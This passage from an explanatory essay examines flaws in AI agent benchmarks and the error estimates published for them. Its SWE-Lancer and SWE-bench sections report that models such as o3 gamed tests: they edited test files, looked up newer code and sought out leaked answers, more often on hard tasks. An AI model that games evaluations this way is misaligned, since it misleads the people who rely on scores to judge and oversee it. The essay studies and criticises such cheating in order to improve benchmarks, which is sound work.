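Zhu and colleagues also give the example of mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n whatever the input. A kernel that always returns 1/n is correct, and no choice of test inputs would expose it. This fault is different, and closer to a failure of task validity, because the task requires no real computation. Kernels that skip the work are also very fast, so these flaws can inflate the reported speed-ups as well as the share of correct kernels.

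The grader also varies only the numbers in the input, not its shape or memory layout. To measure the effect of such gaps, Zhu and colleagues took three generated kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to find flaws in these kernels and write a test for each flaw, then checked the tests by hand. They then ran the tests on all the kernels from an earlier project by the company Sakana AI, and concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the correctness rate by 31%.

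The paper calls this an absolute error. In a November 2025 talk, Daniel Kang, a co-author, said that 31% of the Sakana kernels graded correct were wrong. The two versions agree only if KernelBench had passed every kernel. If it had passed 60%, the true share of correct kernels would be 29% on the paper's version (60 − 31) and about 41% on Kang's (60 × 0.69). The paper doesn't give the pass rates before and after the extra tests, which would show which version is right. Either way, the figure applies to one company's kernels and may not hold for other agents.

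The paper's printed example of a faulty kernel is also doubtful. According to the paper, the kernel reads uninitialised memory when there are more threads (parallel workers) than values to process. But in the printed code, each thread first writes to its own place in memory, and a thread with nothing to process writes 0. The kernel may still be faulty for a different reason. Its method of adding up the results skips some of them when the number of threads is not a power of two.

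These errors matter beyond the benchmark because faster kernels make AI training cheaper. Kang said that people had cited KernelBench as evidence that agents can do AI research and development autonomously. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor writes that every few months someone announces an AI that improves KernelBench scores by about 20 times, and implies that these claims repeatedly turn out to be wrong. A large gain on KernelBench is weak evidence of progress in AI research unless someone has tested the kernels on other inputs.

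### SWE-Lancer and the shortcuts agents take

Agents could access and alter SWE-Lancer's tests, so an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that a Berkeley team got perfect scores on six of eight agent benchmarks, also without solving a task.

Neither result shows how much of any published score came from agents that took such a shortcut. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an AI tool to search the centre's evaluation records for evidence of cheating, and people then confirmed each successful case.

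Five models attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once each. Two runs (0.1%) succeeded because the agent looked up a newer version of the code, and five (0.2%) because it satisfied the tests without properly fixing the issue. All seven runs came from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The search may have missed some cases, so these rates are minimums. CAISI also found that such attempts failed much more often than they succeeded. Some models edited the test files, for instance, but this had no effect because the grader restored the files before scoring.

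Other benchmarks have produced far higher rates of cheating. Gabor cites the developers of GSO, a benchmark in which agents make software run faster, who found that more than half of o3's apparent solutions were cheats. CAISI had caught the same model cheating only twice in 498 tasks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. NIST, which houses CAISI, reports that some leading models cheated on these in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more.

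Difficulty probably explains part of this variation. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to obtain the answers to hard, unseen coding problems instead of working them out, but rarely did so on easy ones. A low average rate of cheating can therefore hide a higher rate on the hardest tasks, which often separate the leading models.

Developers can also remove known shortcuts before they run a benchmark, as the AI company Poolside did for its Laguna models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, because agents could find the reference solutions. Poolside corrected the task files that leaked solutions, then checked its runs and found no significant cheating. This is good evidence that the reported scores were not inflated by cheating, but not that the models would have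 ignored leaked solutions had they remained available.

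## OSWorld, CVE-Bench and BIRD: repairing a benchmark or reporting its errors

Developers who find a fault in a benchmark can either repair it or publish an estimate of the error it causes. Zhu and colleagues repaired faults in OSWorld and CVE-Bench. For BIRD, they instead wrote a sample report that shows how to estimate the error.

### OSWorld and websites that change

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. The agent works in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that is reset for each task, and the grader inspects the machine's final state. Of the 369 tasks, 46 use the Chrome browser, and some of these depend on live websites. The grader often finds a page element by its class name or its position in the page's code. If the site's owner redesigns the page, the grader may no longer find the element and will then fail an agent that did what the user asked.

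Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks had broken because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. They report that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. But the broken tasks make up 28% of the Chrome tasks, so the score fell by that much only if UI-TARS would otherwise have completed all 13. If it would have completed half of them, the loss was about 14 points. The paper gives no scores from before and after the repair, so it is safest to treat 28 points as an upper limit. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the 13 broken ones could lower an agent's score by at most 3.5 points.

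τ-bench's reward for inaction helps weak agents most, whereas broken tasks hurt strong agents most. Suppose one agent can do 80% of the Chrome tasks and another can do 40%, and the broken tasks are as hard as the rest. The two agents would score about 57% and 29%, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 29. The error also grows as more sites change. An agent tested this year could be better than one tested last year and still get the same score.

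In its code repository, UIUC Kang Lab classes this as a task validity problem, in which an agent is marked as failing although it completed the task correctly. By the paper's own definitions, that is an outcome validity problem. Task validity fails only where a website has removed a function that the task needs, because then no agent can complete it. A new grading script fixes the incorrect marking, but a task that has become impossible must be replaced.

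OSWorld had lost checklist points for grading on live pages and for having no oracle solver, a script that completes the tasks correctly. Running one every month would have helped the developers catch changes to the websites, because the script would have failed tasks it used to pass. OSWorld did get the points for correct and solvable tasks because people had checked them, but those checks only covered the websites as they were that day.

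UIUC Kang Lab revised the grading scripts to match the new pages, a fix that takes little work but lasts only until the next redesign. On the project website, Zhu and colleagues advise developers to use frozen websites where possible. These are stored copies that never change, like the ones in WebArena. They are less realistic, because a frozen shop has no new layouts, changing stock or unexpected pop-ups, and an agent that has mastered the copy may fail on the real site. Copies can also have their own faults. WebArena's sites limited how often an agent could send requests, which stopped some agents from completing tasks. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, discusses the trade-off between stability and realism, or "time-invariance trade-off", as one of the main engineering problems in building test environments. One compromise is to compare agents on frozen copies, run a smaller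 set of live tasks to check realism, and date every live score.

### CVE-Bench and tests of dangerous abilities

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites through real security weaknesses. It is named after CVE, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The grader checks whether the agent achieved one of several listed results, such as making a site unavailable. Zhu is the first author of both the CVE-Bench paper and the ABC paper.

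The team used ABC to look for faults and found two, both of which caused false passes. For one type of attack, the grader passed an agent if a certain command appeared in a database's log. But the log can contain commands that never ran, so an agent could pass without a working attack. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5 percentage points. For another type, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether something had contacted it, so agents could pass by contacting the server directly. When the team prevented this, success rates fell by 10%, apparently in percentage points.

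The paper's abstract states that ABC "reduces the performance overestimation by 33%". The main text gives 33% as an absolute figure, not as a third of the error. It matches the 32.5 points from the first repair alone, rounded up. The text doesn't specify whether those points apply to all of CVE-Bench or only to tasks where that attack was possible. It describes the repair as a case study of improving a benchmark during development, so the faults may not have affected any published score.

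This is good evidence that the faults were real, because anyone can confirm that a command can appear in the log without having run. It is much weaker evidence that the checklist led to their discovery, because the authors applied their own checklist to a benchmark they knew well, and no second team searched for faults without it. They write that cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement, but don't say how many experts there were, whether they were independent or what they checked.

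The faults also match the checklist items only loosely. Zhu and colleagues list the log fault under the item that requires the ground truth to include every successful end state. That item mainly prevents false fails, but the log fault caused a false pass. They found the server fault during trial runs for the oracle-solver item, when they noticed that agents passed this attack every time.

A company or government may use the score on a test like CVE-Bench to decide whether a model needs safeguards before release, so errors in the test have different consequences from errors in a customer service test. If the score is too high, the company may restrict a harmless model or pay for protection it doesn't need. If the score is too low, it may release a model that can carry out attacks its safeguards weren't designed to stop. A score that is too low is usually worse, because a company can lift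 a restriction later but can't undo an attack.

Both CVE-Bench repairs lowered scores and so made models look safer. The repairs were correct, but developers of such tests should search at least as hard for successful attacks wrongly marked as failures. CVE-Bench is vulnerable to this error because its grader recognises only the results on its list and fails an agent that does some other kind of damage. Zhu and colleagues use website attacks as their example of why a grader should cover every possible successful outcome. Broken tasks like OSWorld's would also be dangerous here, because the score alone can't distinguish a task that no longer works from an attack that the model can't carry out.

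False passes can also hide danger. Suppose a fault lets a model pass 30 of 100 tasks without the necessary skill. If the next model has the skill to do those 30 tasks and no others, it also scores 30%, and the developers see no change.

### BIRD and the error formula

BIRD tests whether an agent can turn a plain English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the agent's query and a stored reference query on the same database, then compares the results. The grade can be wrong if the reference query is faulty or the question has more than one reasonable answer. One question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, a query could reasonably return all of them or only one, but the grader accepts only the result that matches the reference.

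BIRD's developers relied on agreement between two annotators, which misses any mistake that both of them make. Zhu and colleagues take their error rate from corrections published by Arcwise, which also has an entry on BIRD's leaderboard. In a sample of 500 questions, 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. (The sample was probably slightly smaller, since 11.65% of 500 is not a whole number. 58 out of 498 would fit.)

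The sample report shows what BIRD's developers could have written. It is not a report that they published, and in the ABC audit BIRD's own paper got no points for correcting, discussing or measuring these errors. The sample advises users not to choose a model by its success rate alone, and it includes a formula for adjusting that rate. If p is the reported success rate and e is the share of wrong references, then:

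estimated true rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The first term, p(1 − e), keeps the passes that the grader judged against correct references. The second, (1 − p)e, adds the fails that it judged against wrong ones, on the assumption that the agent was right each time. The top agent on the leaderboard, CHASE-SQL with Gemini, had a reported score of 74.9%:

0.1165 + (1 − 2 × 0.1165) × 0.749 = 0.691, or 69.1%

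The leading agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 66.8% to 71.4%, which implies a test of about 1,500 questions. Zhu and colleagues then give each agent a range of possible ranks, apparently based on which intervals overlap. The 13th-place agent's interval ends at 67.0%, so it just overlaps the leader's, while the 14th-place agent's ends at 66.7% and just misses it. The leader's possible rank therefore ranges from 1 to 13.

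The formula never changes the order of the agents, but it shrinks every gap between them by 23%, which makes more intervals overlap. Without it, the same method would give the leader a rank between 1 and 7. When every agent has answered the same questions, comparing two agents question by question would also usually separate them better than comparing their separate intervals.

A bigger problem is that the formula reverses every verdict based on a wrong reference answer. This is reasonable for passes, because an agent that matches a wrong answer has usually given a wrong answer. But an agent that disagrees with a wrong reference may be right or may be wrong in some other way. The formula would credit an agent that does nothing with 11.65%, even though the sample report cites such an agent's score of 0% as confirmation that the grader is rigorous. On the adjusted leaderboard, the small model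 T5-Base has a reported score of 6.3% but an interval of 14.6% to 18.4%.

For strong agents, a different assumption matters more. The formula treats wrong references as equally common among an agent's passes and its fails. But the annotators made their mistakes before any agent took the test, so it is more natural to assume that wrong references are equally common among the questions an agent can answer and those it can't. A strong agent can answer most questions, so most of the wrong references would turn its correct answers into fails. If every verdict is still reversed, the formula describes how the true rate produces the reported one, and has to be solved backwards:

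true rate = (p − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.749 − 0.1165) / 0.767 = 82.5%

So the same error rate can lower the leader's score by almost six points or raise it by almost eight. The table compares four assumptions and does not account for sampling error.

| Assumption about the wrong references | True rate if the reported score is 74.9% | True rate if the reported score is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common among passes and fails; every verdict reversed (Zhu and colleagues) | 69.1% | 11.7% |
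| Equally common among questions the agent can and can't answer; every verdict reversed | 82.5% | −15.2%, which is impossible |
| Equally common among questions the agent can and can't answer; agent always fails | 84.8% | 0% |
| No assumption about where they fall or which verdicts are wrong | About 63% to 87% | 0% to 11.7% |

A SQL expert's score of 92.96%, given in the sample report, casts doubt on the third assumption. If the expert had failed every question with a wrong reference, the highest possible score would have been 88.35%. Unless the expert's questions had fewer wrong references, the grader must have passed the expert on at least about 40% of those questions. The expert may have read ambiguous questions the same way as the annotators, or some faulty reference queries may happen to return the right result.

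Developers can avoid these assumptions by regrading each agent's queries against the corrected references. They could then count how many verdicts change in each direction, much as Yu and colleagues did when they ran new tests on old SWE-bench patches. Unlike the formula, this would give each agent its own error estimate and could change the ranking. Publishing the error rate is still useful despite the formula's faults, because readers can use it to calculate the range in the last row.

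### Whether reporting has improved

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (May 2026) scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five categories: the exact version of the benchmark, the harness (the software that gives a model tools and decides when it must stop), the model's settings, the cost of the runs, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. OSWorld's paper scored 0.30, and none of the eight agent papers reported what its runs had cost.

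These scores can't show whether reporting has improved since ABC, because all eight agent papers are older than the checklist. To find out, someone would have to score papers published after July 2025 in the same way. The scores are also rough, because one auditor assigned them in a single pass and judged OSWorld and MLE-bench from the abstract and code repository alone after the web versions of the papers failed to load. The harness category, which applies only to agents, raises the agent average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. In their table, the agent papers average 0.44 on that category and 0.36 on the other four, so leaving it out would widen the gap.

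MLE-bench scored only 0.30 in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, although it had earned 92.3 out of 100 for reporting in the ABC audit. The two results are compatible because ABC mostly covers what developers disclose about the test, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi examine what developers disclose about the runs behind the scores. They began their audit after finding two reports with SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports had used different harnesses.

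PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide from the AI platform Hugging Face, describes a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where changing the harness lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The difference shrank when the agents had more time, so the time limit probably caused much of it. ABC requires developers to say whether they are testing a model or a whole agent, but it has no item for the harness version or cost behind each score.

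The Hugging Face guide, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), appeared in November. According to PyTorchKR, its worked example is a task in which an agent analyses light-scattering measurements of graphene, a form of carbon. The agent must fit curves to the peaks in the data and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. A script that skipped the fitting and read off the heights of the peaks got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide then added a check on the fitted values for each peak. ABC's do-nothing agent would not have exposed this fault, because it would have produced no ratio. A script that takes the easiest shortcut its author can think of is a stronger test, but each kind of task needs a new script.

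The example also shows why developers should read the records of an agent's steps. With three runs on each of the eight tasks, gpt-oss-120b would have scored 11 out of 24, or 46%. It produced no results file in 11 of its 13 failed runs and got the fit wrong in only two. Fitting curves was therefore not its main weakness, since it was right in 11 of the 13 runs that produced a file. These are small numbers from artificial data, and they describe a development set, not a finished benchmark.

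Steunebrink's guide, published in December 2026, uses ABC's terms "task validity" and "outcome validity" but also covers which tasks to include. It recommends tasks that have real business value, come from experts in the field and are about as hard as the best current models can manage. ABC has no items on these criteria. The guide also covers rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading work that has no single correct answer, such as consulting advice. It recommends testing the grading in a trial with human judges and control submissions. ABC's nearest item requires evidence that an AI judge is accurate, but does not explain how to write the judge's criteria.

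Developers who follow the advice on difficulty must keep writing and checking new tasks, because tasks at the limit of current ability become too easy as models improve. Gui's results suggest that hard tasks may also need the most protection against shortcuts.
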